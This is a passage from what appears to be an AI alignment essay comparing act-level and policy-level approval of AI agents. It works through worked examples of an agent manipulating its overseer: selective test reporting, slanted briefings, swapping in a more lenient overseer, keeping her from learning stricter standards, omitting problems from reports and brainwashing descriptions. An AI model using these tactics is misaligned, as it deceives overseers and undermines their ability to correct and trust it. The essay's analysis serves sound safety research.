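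| Reports the best of three, and she thinks it ran one | 0.62 | 89% |

The most persuasive investigation passes every good project and two-thirds of the bad ones, for an approval rate of 0.5/0.6 = 83%. The agent can exceed this limit only if the overseer doesn't know that it reports the best of three tests. If she knows, she never approves, because a positive report isn't strong enough to convince her. The agent would then be better off if it could commit to running a single test.

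Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender of the information can bind itself in this way, and they give examples where this is roughly true. Medical journals, for instance, consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A similar rule for the agent would expose the three tries, but it wouldn't hinder the prosecutor, who discloses his design from the start. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who can commit gains at least as much as it would from any other kind of communication with the same rational receiver.

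The prosecutor's investigation does not make the judge's verdicts more accurate. She would acquit everyone without it and be right 70% of the time. With it, she is right about half of the 60% of defendants she convicts and all of the 40% she acquits, which is also 70% overall. It is debatable whether the prosecutor has manipulated her. Her beliefs become somewhat more accurate, so he has not under the definition based on accuracy, but he designed the evidence to be useless for her decision.

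Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much a person can learn from such a sender when there are several facts to learn. In their model, an AI sees a string of bits and sends a message to a person, who guesses each bit. She wants to guess correctly, while the AI wants her to guess 1 as often as possible. If the AI uses its best strategy, she guesses at most 1.5 times as many bits correctly as she would with no message. If the bits are independent, she gains nothing, just like the judge. She can gain if the bits are correlated, probably because a message that misleads her about one bit can reveal another. In a six-bit example, she guesses about a quarter more bits correctly than she would with no message.

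The overseer might do better with several rival senders than with one. According to Yachbes and Tardos's summary, *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina et al., 2025) proves that competition between differently misaligned AIs can leave a person about as well off as one perfectly aligned AI would. The main condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' goals is close to that person's own.

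Approval can also follow a curve instead of jumping at a threshold. If it rises steeply at first and then levels off as the overseer becomes more confident that a project is good, the agent does best by revealing nothing. If it rises slowly at first and then steeply, the agent does best by revealing everything. Suppose the overseer initially thinks the project has a 0.5 chance of being good. If her rating is the square root of her belief, she gives 0.71 if she learns nothing and 0.5 on average if she learns the truth. If her rating is the square of her belief, she gives 0.25 if she learns nothing and 0.5 on average if she learns the truth. An overseer who reserves high ratings for near-certainty can therefore give even a selfish agent a reason to inform her fully, but she will then give low ratings to many projects that are probably good.

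### From beliefs to standards

So far the agent could not affect the fact in question. Stuart Armstrong's post *Learning and manipulating learning* uses a tossed coin that nobody has seen yet to show what changes when it can. An agent that only looks at the coin has an even chance of finding heads, while one that can also turn it over can guarantee heads. Both seem to be learning which side is up, but the expected-belief result applies only to the agent that just looks.

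An overseer's standards can be like the coin, because the agent's acts can change them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns a reward function, which is a rule for scoring everything that happens. While it learns, the agent acts to get a high score under whatever rule it ends up learning. The reward function corresponds to the overseer's standards.

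A learning process gives each possible standard R a probability P(R | h), where h is the complete history of what the agent did and observed. Under a policy π, the expected standard is

Σ P(h | π) · Σ P(R | h) · R

This is a weighted average. An equal mix of two standards, for instance, gives every outcome a score halfway between theirs. Armstrong and colleagues then distinguish three properties:

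- A process is **riggable** if the expected standard depends on the agent's policy.
- It is **unriggable** if the expected standard is the same for every policy, at every point in the history.
- It is **uninfluenceable** if the standard depends only on facts outside the agent's control, and the agent's observations merely tell it about those facts.

An uninfluenceable process satisfies P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), where the sum runs over every possible world μ. Such a process is always unriggable. By the expected-belief result, the agent's later beliefs about μ average out to its present ones whatever it does, so the expected standard stays the same too.

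In the paper's running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its standard. Being a banker is easier, so the child scores 10 if it learns the banker standard and 1 if it learns the doctor standard. The child's prior beliefs about its parents determine which kind of process this is.

| The child's prior belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
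|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | ½ | ½ | uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | ½ | ½ | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals what they both think. But if the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of which parent to ask determines the standard it is judged by, so it asks the mother and scores 10.

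When the four combinations are equally likely, the child can't change the odds by choosing which parent to ask, since each parent is equally likely to give either answer. But the parents' answers can't determine a right standard for the child to discover. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child would become certain of the banker standard if it asked the mother, and of the doctor standard if it asked the father. For both conclusions to be correct, the right standard would have to be both banker and doctor, which is impossible.

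In a later post, *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong argues that new information usually upsets such a balance. Suppose the child finds its mother's diary and now thinks there is an 80% chance that she will say "banker". It expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 from asking her and still 5.5 from asking its father, so the process has become riggable and the child asks her. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the child would have learned as much about its father's answer as about its mother's, and would have had no reason to prefer asking either.

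A process can be riggable even if it looks like a careful search for the truth. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI must learn whether people prefer cake or death by asking two guards, one of whom always lies. It must first become 99% sure which guard is truthful, then ask him and act on his answer. Suppose it is 98% sure, expects him to say "cake", and death would be easier to provide. It then does best to stop investigating, or to force him to say "death". If it had to question a random guard immediately and accept his answer, it would have no such opportunity, though it might well be following the liar.

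### A chess player that would rather lose

An agent can't control the average standard of an unriggable process, but it may still control which standard applies in which situation. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it gets a reward if the other side wins.

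Whether or not the agent swaps the rewards, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win and a 50% chance for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But if it swaps them, it is always rewarded for its own side losing. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and loses on purpose.

An assistant could do something similar with an overseer who is strict on half of all days. Suppose she gives an easy job 8 and a hard one 7 on lenient days, but an easy job 7 and a hard one 2 on strict days. Without making her any less strict, the assistant can average 7 by doing its hard jobs on lenient days and its easy ones on strict days. If it did the reverse, it would average 5.

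Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse to the rule that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected standard after every history. The same behaviour is optimal for an agent under both processes.

This result is less reassuring because the matching process may use very odd standards. For the child with four equally likely combinations, one such process assigns 1½ times the banker standard minus half the doctor standard to the world where both parents say "banker", and an equal mix of the two standards to the worlds where they disagree. When the mother says "banker", these assignments average out to exactly the banker standard, as they should, but nobody would have proposed them as an account of what the child ought to become. The theorem also covers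 the chess player, so there is an uninfluenceable process under which the player would still swap the rewards and lose on purpose.

### Accepting a sure loss

Riggable processes can lead to worse behaviour. In the earlier example, the child's mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Suppose asking the mother now lowers the score by 1 point under either standard.

| | Score by the banker standard | Score by the doctor standard |
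|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother and learn "banker" | **9** | 0 |
| Ask the father and learn "doctor" | 10 | **1** |

Asking the father is better by both of the standards the child might learn. But the child judges each choice by the standard it will hold afterwards, so it compares the two numbers in bold, 9 and 1, and asks the mother. It ends up with the easier standard, at a sure loss by either one.

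An agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another by every standard. For each standard, we can set a mark that the better policy always scores above and the worse policy always scores below. The expected standard is the same under both policies, so the average mark is too, and the better policy must have the higher expected score.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if its reward functions could be reassigned so that the best policy accepts a sure loss, meaning a loss according to every one of them. A riggable process needn't have this effect with its actual rewards. In the original example, asking the mother carried no extra penalty, and the child lost nothing by it.

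They also trained simple agents on a small grid with money to the north, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south, worth 1 to a doctor. The father stood one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east, and each move reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that had asked neither parent gave the banker's and doctor's standards equal weight. For comparison, they trained a counterfactual agent, which used the standard the mother would have given if asked. They treated her answer as correct.

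| Prior belief | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its score as it saw it | Its correct score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, because he is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
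| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother was certain to say "banker", the ordinary agent walked over to hear her answer even though it could already predict what she would say, because only hearing the answer would change its standard. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", it avoided them, because asking would have committed it to the less rewarding standard, whereas not asking let it keep giving half its weight to the banker's. An assistant with the same structure would have reason to avoid an overseer who was about to correct it.

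Even an uninfluenceable process doesn't necessarily protect the overseer herself. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagines an agent whose fixed standard is how much its human teacher smiles. The process is uninfluenceable because the agent can't change this standard, but the agent still has an incentive to give her drugs that make her smile. Similarly, an assistant whose fixed standard is "get high ratings from the later overseer" can't change the standard but still gains by slanting its briefing. The standard therefore has to be fixed and also has to score something other than the overseer's later state of mind.

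Fixing a standard also has a drawback. Armstrong and colleagues observe that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. To make the process uninfluenceable, people would have to define many things rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and what counts as a "parent".

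## Which kinds of manipulation stop paying when policies are judged in advance?

Policy-level approval fixes the standard in advance and takes it from the overseer herself. A policy's score uses only the beliefs and values she held before day 1:

V₀(π) = Σ P₀(w | π) · U₀(w)

Each course of events w includes her later ratings. Write r(w) for the total of the ratings she gives in w, and P for the agent's own probabilities. Under act-level approval, a farsighted agent picks the policy with the highest value of

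G(π) = Σ P(w | π) · r(w)

Suppose two policies lead to the same work at the same cost, but the second also makes the overseer more generous, so that r(w) is always 5 points higher. G is then 5 points higher for the second policy, but V₀ is the same for both unless she already cares, before day 1, how generous she will later be. If she dislikes an assistant trying to change her opinions, V₀ is lower for the second policy, which is one reason she gave the slanted policy a 2 and the plain one a 7.

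A policy therefore scores no higher merely because it changes her later rating. It can still score higher if the changed rating leads to events she values, for instance by changing a decision she makes. The result also depends on what U₀ contains. If all she wants before day 1 is to feel pleased on day 2, her later state of mind is part of the objective, and the incentive to manipulate it returns.

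### What the agent no longer gains

**Selective evidence.** An agent that secretly reported the best of three tests won the overseer's approval for its project 89% of the time, while an agent that ran no test won it 0% of the time. Suppose a good project is worth 10 to her, a bad one is worth nothing, and nothing depends on what she believes. The project is good half the time under either policy, so both score 5 when she judges them in advance. The prosecutor's method, which won approval 83% of the time, also scores 5.

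An honest test also scores 5, minus the value of any resources it uses. The objective no longer rewards the agent for raising the overseer's belief, even by good means, so the agent has a reason to inform her only if she wants to know the truth or can use it. Most overseers would want to know the truth and to use it, so they would score full reporting above selective reporting.

**Lowered standards.** After the slanted briefing, the overseer gave a 9 to work she would otherwise have given a 4. The policy-level objective scores that work by U₀, whatever she has read since. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable, because it applies the same standard after every possible history. The assistant also no longer gains by saving its hard jobs for the overseer's lenient days, since U₀ gives a job the same value whatever her mood when she receives it.

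Even a myopic agent can have an incentive to flatter the overseer in a briefing if she rates it after reading it, because the flattery has already affected her judgment. If she instead rates the whole policy before day 1, she hasn't read any compliments yet, so the agent gets no credit for their effect on her judgment. She might still score a policy of writing warmly slightly higher if she likes warm messages. Rating each proposed act before the agent carries it out has a similar effect within a single step.

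**Replacing the overseer.** Christiano, in *Approval directed agents*, counts it as an advantage that an approval-directed agent can change its own overseer, since this lets it correct flaws in its design if people want it to. But under act-level approval, the current overseer rates each act, so a farsighted agent gains by bringing in someone easier to please. A myopic agent wouldn't plan this, but it could still end up with an overseer nobody would have chosen at the start. Suppose Anna approves a handover to Ben, and Ben later approves a handover to Carl, whom Anna would have refused. If the policy is judged from Anna's standpoint at the start, her opinion of Carl counts at both handovers. She can still approve a policy that hands the job to a specialist if the work turns technical.

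The same reasoning applies to Christiano's worry that a later Arthur might seize the keyboard and enter top marks. Those marks would be one more event in w, and Hugh has no reason to value them when he judges the policy in advance.

**Keeping the overseer from learning.** In the experiments by Armstrong and colleagues, an agent avoided asking either parent when their answers would have given it a less rewarding standard. Suppose the overseer plans to take a course on the morning of day 2 that would make her stricter and lower her score for the work from 4 to 1. A farsighted assistant gains 3 points by filling her morning with meetings. Under policy-level approval it gains nothing by doing this, because the course can't lower its score. It also can't raise its score by encouraging her to go, unless she valued the course beforehand.

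Economists have studied a similar remedy for lobbying inside firms. In a 1988 paper on what he called influence activities, Paul Milgrom considered employees who spend time and ingenuity trying to sway their managers' decisions. They have a reason to do this only if a manager is free to decide in their favour, so a firm can remove the reward by limiting that freedom. If a firm promotes people strictly by seniority, for example, nobody gains by charming the manager, but she also can't promote the person she has found to be best at the job. Milgrom therefore favoured limits mainly for decisions that matter a lot to employees and little to the firm.

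Policy-level approval limits the overseer's discretion over ratings in much the same way. It can lose less information than a seniority rule, because a policy can include instructions for responding to new facts.

### Policy alignment

Demski's essay *Policy Alignment* (2018) proposes an objective of this kind. He imagines a robot helping a perfectly rational human, who has a probability function Pₕ and a utility function Uₕ. The robot is in an epistemic state e, meaning that it has certain information, and it has to choose an act. R(e) = a stands for the proposition "the robot does a when it is in state e". The human would like the robot to choose the act a with the highest value of

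Σ Pₕ(s | R(e) = a) · Uₕ(s)

where the sum runs over every complete state of the world s.

The human supposes only that the robot would do a if it were in state e, not that e has happened, and otherwise uses the beliefs she already has. Demski compares this with updateless decision theory, which stops an agent from disagreeing with its later self by having it choose using a fixed prior. Policy alignment uses the human's prior to settle disagreements between her and the robot.

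The usual alternative is value learning, in which a robot learns what the human values and pursues it using its own beliefs. The formula then uses the robot's probabilities in place of Pₕ but keeps Uₕ. Demski has two objections to value learning that would apply even if the robot could learn the human's values perfectly.

His first objection is that her choices may not reveal her beliefs separately from her values. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 points and a 10% chance of losing 100 both subtract 10 from a plan's expected value, so someone who watched her reject the plan couldn't tell which risk she had in mind. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker showed that probabilities and utilities can trade off in this way across all of a person's preferences without changing any decision. A policy-aligned robot doesn't need to separate probabilities from utilities, because it uses only their combination.

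The second objection concerns cases where the robot and the human disagree. Suppose a plan will gain 10 points if it works and lose 10 if it fails. The robot thinks it has a 90% chance of working, and the human thinks it has a 10% chance. The plan is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points by the robot's beliefs and −8 by the human's. If there is no time to find out who is right, a value-learning robot carries out the plan and a policy-aligned one doesn't.

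A value-learning robot has a reason to get round her objection, because it regards her opposition as a mistake that will lose her 8 points. Demski notes that such a robot can always resist people if it is confident enough that they are being irrational. A policy-aligned robot may also think the plan is good, but it scores the plan by the beliefs she held before any persuasion, so talking her into it doesn't raise the score. Demski thinks this could make a robot more willing to accept correction, though he doesn't think the formula guarantees it.

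The robot still needs its own beliefs to estimate the human's. Demski considers this less dangerous than letting the robot act on its own view of the plan, since a robot that knows she would object won't go ahead. The robot can still go wrong if it estimates Pₕ or Uₕ badly.

#### Relying on beliefs that may be poor

One objection is that human beliefs are often poor, and a capable robot will know many things its overseer doesn't. A commenter on the essay gave the example of a robot that knows the winning lottery numbers but has no chance to explain how. He thought the robot should buy the ticket for him, even though he would disapprove.

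Demski answered that this depends on how far the human trusts the robot's beliefs. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and the prize is $1 million. The human can't judge the numbers, but she can judge the policy "buy a ticket whenever you are sure of the numbers". If she thinks the robot is right half the time when it is sure, she expects the policy to gain about $500,000 on average each time the robot uses it. If she thinks it is right once in ten million times, she expects the policy to lose 90 cents on average. The robot buys a ticket only in the first case, even if it knows the numbers in both.

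A robot that picks acts this way will mostly behave as if it had updated on what it learns. If the overseer trusts a thermometer, she will approve a policy of cooling the room when the reading is high, and the robot can follow that policy without asking her again. If she trusts a machine-learning algorithm more than her own judgment, the robot can run the algorithm and use its output.

The lottery robot's overseer may not trust it when she should. Under act-level approval, the robot could earn more by persuading her that it is reliable, whether or not it is. Under policy alignment, only the trust she had at the start matters, so claiming to be reliable doesn't help. Good evidence of its reliability doesn't help either, unless the policy she approved specifies how to use such evidence.

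Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", was less sure that anyone's present beliefs deserve this role. He was confused about what his own probabilities should be and would change them if someone solved the underlying philosophical problems, so he might not want an AI to use them uncritically. Demski replied that a person who knows she is confused will expect good arguments to change her mind, so a policy chosen from her standpoint could put a lot of effort into finding them. But he did "not entirely" accept updateless decision theory, and he accepted the policy-alignment proposal only to the same extent.

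### Explanations that change the overseer

The commenter who raised the lottery case, very probably the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, also asked whether such a robot could manipulate its human. The comment's "strawman" reading of Demski's essay as a case for imitating people also appears, in almost the same words, in Shah (2018), *Alignment Newsletter #13*.

Shah questions how a policy-aligned AI could outperform a person, since an AI would normally do so by predicting better what will happen, but policy alignment uses the person's predictions. Perhaps the AI could explain its plan, and the person would then approve of something she would have rejected before. But the explanation would have changed her beliefs or values, and the AI would have become aligned with "a thing that I can manipulate". Shah was still generally in favour of approaches like this one, though he said he was confused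 about the theory.

Another commenter answered this in a separate thread while questioning a different claim of Demski's, pointing out that the AI scores its acts by the human's present beliefs and values. If it used her future ones, it would have a reason to change them. So an explanation can still change her mind, but this doesn't improve its score.

The commenter then saw a difficulty with Demski's claim that the AI could search for a plan using more computing power than the human has, and then tell her the answer. She would approve of an act called "tell me the right answer". But the AI actually utters a particular string of words, and she has no reason beforehand to think that this string is right, so the AI would keep quiet. Allowing "tell me the right answer" as a basic act doesn't help much, because one could equally allow "do the right thing", and the AI would be free to pursue its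 own idea of what is right.

Demski said he would try to write up a proof that the AI could give the answer. His formula suggests how the proof might go. Suppose there are a thousand possible delivery routes and a planning program has picked route 7. If the overseer considers "say route 7" with no context, she gives route 7 a one in a thousand chance of being the best. But under the formula she judges an act in a situation, here "say route 7 if the planner has picked route 7". If she expects the planner to be right 95% of the time, she prefers this to naming any other route. She can approve the AI's answer without knowing it in advance, as long as she understands the situation well enough to see why the answer would probably be right.

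This also answers most of Shah's objection. The AI can explain things to the overseer because she already wanted explanations when she judged the policy, and it gains nothing by slanting them. The objection applies again if she approves the policy "explain your plan, then do it if I agree", because her later agreement decides whether the AI carries out the plan.

### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

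Wireheading means obtaining reward by interfering with whatever supplies it. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* divides the problem in two, which helps explain why a fixed standpoint works against so many kinds of manipulation at once.

The "easy problem" concerns an agent that predicts how much reward it will receive and acts to increase it. Suppose people train a system to recognise successful bridge-building and reward an agent whenever the system detects it. The agent could play a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. Its designers could train the system to recognise that trick, but they can't anticipate every trick, and the agent may keep getting cleverer.

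The solution Demski describes, which Byrnes traces back to Daniel Dewey (2011) and Nick Hay (2005), is an **observation-utility agent**. Such an agent judges its plans with its current utility function, not by what the function will report later. A plan to alter the function so that it reports a higher number normally scores badly, because the agent scores the plan with the unaltered function, which assigns no value to the alteration. The designers therefore don't have to list the ways the function could be altered.

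The "hard problem" appears when the utility function refers to a person. If it measures how much she likes the results, the agent can raise the measurement by changing what she likes, and this is a success by the function's own standard. Demski suggests that approval-direction does for the human what observation-utility agents do for the utility function.

Byrnes's restatement of March 2026 sets out the parallel, which the table summarises.

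| What evaluates the agent | If the agent maximises the later evaluation | If the present evaluator judges the plan |
|---|---|---|
| A utility function (the easy problem) | It edits the function | The unedited function gives the editing plan a low score |
| A human (the hard problem) | It manipulates or deceives her | The human who has not been manipulated gives the plan a low score |

Policy-level approval belongs in the right-hand column, provided the evaluator stays the same from then on. The list of removed incentives above could be longer, because this kind of approval removes the incentive for any manipulation that works only by changing the later evaluation. Demski's designers don't need a list of tricks for the same reason.

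Both authors see practical problems. Demski asks how an agent that seeks approval only for single acts can compete with one that plans ahead, and how anyone could trust a learned model of a human's judgments. Policy-level approval eases the first problem, because the agent can plan as far ahead as it likes towards outcomes the overseer valued at the start.

Byrnes explains why such a model would be necessary. A person going about her day considers several plans a second, and an AI doing a useful amount of work might need billions or trillions of evaluations. No human overseer could do that many, and she might not understand the plans anyway. A model imitating her would have to do the evaluations, and it could mispredict her judgments. It would also be limited by what she knows. If the AI were inventing new technology, a model of its present overseer might be unable to judge whether a technical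 step was a good one.

Byrnes uses an everyday human example as evidence that powerful general intelligence is compatible with this kind of motivation. In his example, Alex is proud of his honesty and would love praise from Hugh, whom he greatly admires and who also prizes honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking him honest, and Hugh would later be impressed. But when Alex considers the plan, he imagines that Hugh, as he is now, would be appalled by it. Byrnes thinks the brain has an innate reward for thoughts like these, which he calls "Approval Reward".

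If Byrnes is right, an agent can want someone's approval and still reject a plan to get it by deception, even when the plan would work. He acknowledges that Alex might deceive Hugh anyway, since people have other motives. He also doesn't know how to build an AI with this motivation, or whether the two practical problems can be solved, and he is sceptical of the training methods that Christiano proposed for building approval-directed agents.

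### Is it the policy or the standpoint?

Under policy-level approval, the overseer judges in advance, and she judges a whole policy instead of a single act. We can separate the effects of these two changes in the briefing example by inventing more scores for the two missing combinations.

Suppose the overseer rates each act before day 1, after hearing a full description of it. She gives the plain briefing a 6, as before, but gives the slanted one a 1 because she now knows that it exaggerates. She gives the work a 4 either way, since no briefing has lowered her standards yet. Suppose instead that she rates each policy as a whole at the end of day 2. She gives a 5 to the two days that began with the plain briefing and a 9 to the two that began with the slanted one, because by then the slanted briefing has changed what she expects.

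| | Judged before day 1 | Judged as events unfold, or afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate acts, ratings added up** | Plain 6 + 4 = **10**, slanted 1 + 4 = 5 | Plain 6 + 4 = 10, slanted 5 + 9 = **14** |
| **The whole policy** | Plain **7**, slanted 2 | Plain 5, slanted **9** |

Whatever she rates, the plain briefing scores higher in the left column and the slanted one scores higher in the right, so it is the earlier standpoint that removes the incentive. The full description isn't essential here, because even if she had missed the exaggeration and given the slanted briefing the same 5 as on day 1, it would have earned 5 + 4 = 9, still less than the plain briefing's 10.

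Rating a whole policy therefore gives no protection against manipulation if the overseer rates it only after it has been carried out. An annual review, for example, judges a year of someone's work at once, but the reviewer has spent that year hearing from the person under review.

Judging whole policies also helps because acts that are harmless individually can be manipulative in combination. Suppose the assistant writes ten weekly reports on a project, and one small problem comes up each week. Reading about a problem takes time that the overseer values at 1 point. She learns nothing from one or two mentions, since any project has small problems. If at least three reports mention a problem, she realises that the project is in trouble, and knowing this is worth 20 points to her.

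Suppose the overseer rates each of ten reports in advance, assuming that the other nine mention no problems. Mentioning a problem scores −1 and leaving it out scores 0, so she approves every omission. If she compares whole policies instead, leaving out all ten problems scores 0 and mentioning all ten scores 20 − 10 = 10, so she prefers the full reports.

An assistant that receives weekly ratings may have its own reason to leave the problems out, because an overseer who believes the project is healthy will probably judge its work more kindly. It takes at least eight omissions to give her that belief, and an overseer who checks proposed reports one at a time could let them all through.

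The coin example from updateless decision theory has the same structure. An agent that chose each act separately could end up with the smaller prize, even if it evaluated every act from a fixed prior.

Despite its name, Demski's formula for policy alignment belongs in the top-left cell of the table, because it fixes the human's standpoint but picks one act for one situation e. He says he will "somewhat ignore" the difference between this and choosing a complete rule. To choose a complete rule, the robot would have to score whole policies by the human's beliefs and values, as the policy-level formula does. Under Demski's formula as written, the robot no longer gains by changing the human's later judgment, but it could still leave a problem out of all ten reports.

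Someone also has to decide when to fix the standpoint. Demski considers a related choice in an earlier essay, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent in that essay uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs the algorithm briefly and uses those early beliefs to choose a policy. The policy then determines how the agent uses the better beliefs that come later.

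An example from Demski's discussion of policy alignment shows why an agent might want to choose its policy early. A reliable predictor puts $1,000 in a box if it expects the agent to take only half of the contents, and $10 otherwise. An agent that already knows the contents sees no reason to leave half, so the predictor puts in $10 and the agent gets $10. If the agent had settled on taking half before knowing the contents, it would have got $500. But an agent that chooses too early may not understand what its policies would lead to. Demski called the method "a dirty trick" and found no principled way to decide when the agent should choose.

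He suggests that the human's beliefs may be the right ones to hold fixed, which avoids the need to find a suitable early state of the AI. The overseer still has to choose a time. She needs to know enough about the work to judge policies sensibly, but if she learns about it from the assistant, waiting gives the assistant more chances to influence her. Once she has chosen, the policy is locked in. The policy may be able to search for better policies and copy them, but Demski thought one would need to analyse how it did so before relying on that.

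## Can an agent win advance approval for a policy the overseer would reject if she understood it?

An overseer who judges policies in advance still has to learn what each policy is, usually from a description somebody wrote. In the briefing example, she gave the slanted policy a 2 because she knew the briefing would exaggerate. The assistant could instead describe the same policy as "a vivid briefing, then the work", promise better results and not mention the slant. If she gives this proposal an 8, it beats the plain policy's 7, and she has approved a policy she would have scored 2 if she had understood it.

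The formula for V₀(π) leaves no room for this, because it uses her beliefs about what π itself would lead to. A human overseer rates a description d, so her actual rating is

R(d, B₀(d))

where B₀(d) stands for her beliefs and standards after reading d. As with a briefing that she rates after reading it, the description has already worked on her by the time she rates it. Judging in advance therefore gives the agent a reason to manipulate the earlier overseer instead of the later one.

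The agent can't avoid the problem by showing the overseer its complete policy, except in very small cases. Demski raises this difficulty in *Policy Alignment*, noting that the agent's evidence may include long streams of data that people can't interpret, and that the overseer may be unable to conceive of some important possibilities. He suggests that the agent choose among compact representations of policies. But a policy written as a short computer program could still be beyond human understanding, and he thinks it's unclear what would make a representation correct.

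### Why a bad policy might score 8

The slanted policy could get its 8 for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | What happens | What would correct the score |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading description | The proposal leaves out the exaggeration | Telling her the missing facts |
| A description that sways her | The proposal mentions the exaggeration, but persuades her that good assistants dramatise | Giving her the same facts in neutral words |
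| A search that happens on her errors | The proposal is complete and neutral, but she underestimates how badly the briefing would mislead her | Judging the policy again, more carefully |

A description that misleads or sways the overseer is manipulation if the agent chose the words because they raise approval. In the last row, nobody has tried to change her mind. She has misjudged some of the many policies on offer, and an honest agent has proposed the one she rates highest. The later overseer will still read a slanted briefing.

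### The sequence that brainwashes Hugh

A commenter on Christiano's essay about approval-directed agents described an extreme case in which someone has unlimited computing power and an exact scan of Hugh, the overseer. For every option open to Arthur, the agent, a simulated copy of Hugh reads a detailed description and turns a dial to show how much he approves. Arthur then takes the option with the highest setting. The commenter predicted that this procedure would find a sequence of actions that brainwashes Hugh into approving.

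According to one reply, the procedure finds such a sequence only if it searches through whole sequences and Hugh rates each one as a whole. If it searches through single actions, it finds only single actions that lead Hugh to approve. According to the same reply, the sequence would do its harm when someone described it to Hugh, not when Arthur carried it out.

Policy-level approval is exposed to this danger because the overseer rates whole policies. But a single act can also be complicated. A ten-word message drawn from a vocabulary of a thousand words has 10³⁰ possible versions, and one of them might manipulate Hugh as effectively as any sequence would. Another reply in the same discussion accepted that a long enough search will find actions that Hugh misjudges, even if the process that generates them is dumb. Rating acts separately therefore helps mainly by keeping each description short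 and the number of options small.

The harm comes from the description, which is somewhat reassuring because it means the search doesn't favour sequences with bad consequences. But it doesn't favour good ones either, because Hugh's top mark reflects the description's effect on him and is almost no evidence of what Arthur will do next. If the real Hugh reads the proposals, he gets brainwashed himself.

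### How much a wide search exaggerates

A search for the policy the overseer rates highest can select one she has mistakenly overrated, even if no description sways her. The option with the highest estimate is often one whose estimate is too high, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

If a policy covers 10 situations with 4 possible acts in each, there are 10 × 4 = 40 pairs of a situation and an act, but 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible policies. To isolate the effect of errors, assume that all the acts are equally good and that the overseer's errors follow a bell curve.

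When the overseer rates single acts, each of the 40 ratings has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of four such errors averages 1.03. An agent that picks the best-rated act in each of the 10 situations therefore gets a total rating about 10 × 1.03 = 10.3 points too high.

The sum of the errors in ten independent act ratings has a variance of 10, so its standard deviation is √10 = 3.16. Suppose each policy gets a single rating, with an independent error that has this same standard deviation. The largest of 1,048,576 such errors averages 4.87 standard deviations, so the winning policy's rating is about 4.87 × 3.16 = 15.4 points too high.

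Both calculations multiply the standard deviation of the errors by the average maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses the same rule to explain why the highest bidder at an auction tends to overpay.

There are about 26,000 times as many policies as pairs, yet the exaggeration is only half as large again. The average maximum grows very slowly with the number of options. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove an upper limit on the expected exaggeration when an agent picks the best-rated of K options:

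√(2v log K)

Here v is the variance of the errors, and the formula leaves out any error that applies equally to every option. For the million policies it gives √(2 × 10 × 13.86) = 16.7. The proof assumes that extreme errors are about as rare as on a bell curve, so it doesn't cover the brainwashing sequence, where one rare description could push the rating to the top of any scale.

An exaggerated rating harms the overseer only when policies differ in quality and her errors lead the agent to a worse one. In this example she will be disappointed, but she would have done no better with any other policy. Her errors are less likely to lead the agent to a worse policy when the differences between the options are bigger. A table in Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) illustrates this for three options and errors with a standard deviation of 1.

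| Gap between the options' true values | Average exaggeration of the winner | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |

A wide search can be worthwhile despite its errors. If the million policies' true values also followed a bell curve with the same spread as the errors, the winner's rating would be about 10.9 points too high by Arbuzov's formula, but the winner would be better than the average policy by the same amount.

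### When the errors are correlated

The figure of 15.4 rests on the unrealistic assumption that the overseer's errors about different policies are unrelated. A real overseer who overrates one policy will probably also overrate another that differs from it in only one situation out of ten.

At the opposite extreme, she might rate each policy by adding up her ratings of its acts. The errors of two policies that share seven acts then have a correlation of 0.7. All 1,048,576 errors are sums drawn from the same 40 numbers, and the best-rated policy is the one with the best-rated act in every situation. Its rating is 10.3 points too high, the same exaggeration as when she rates single acts. If some of her error concerns single acts and the rest concerns how acts combine, the exaggeration falls between 10.3 and 15.4.

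Rating whole policies thus adds risk because the overseer can misjudge combinations of acts, but the need to judge combinations was also the reason to rate policies as a whole. Doing so is worthwhile if she notices real patterns, like the omissions in the ten weekly reports, more often than she imagines false ones.

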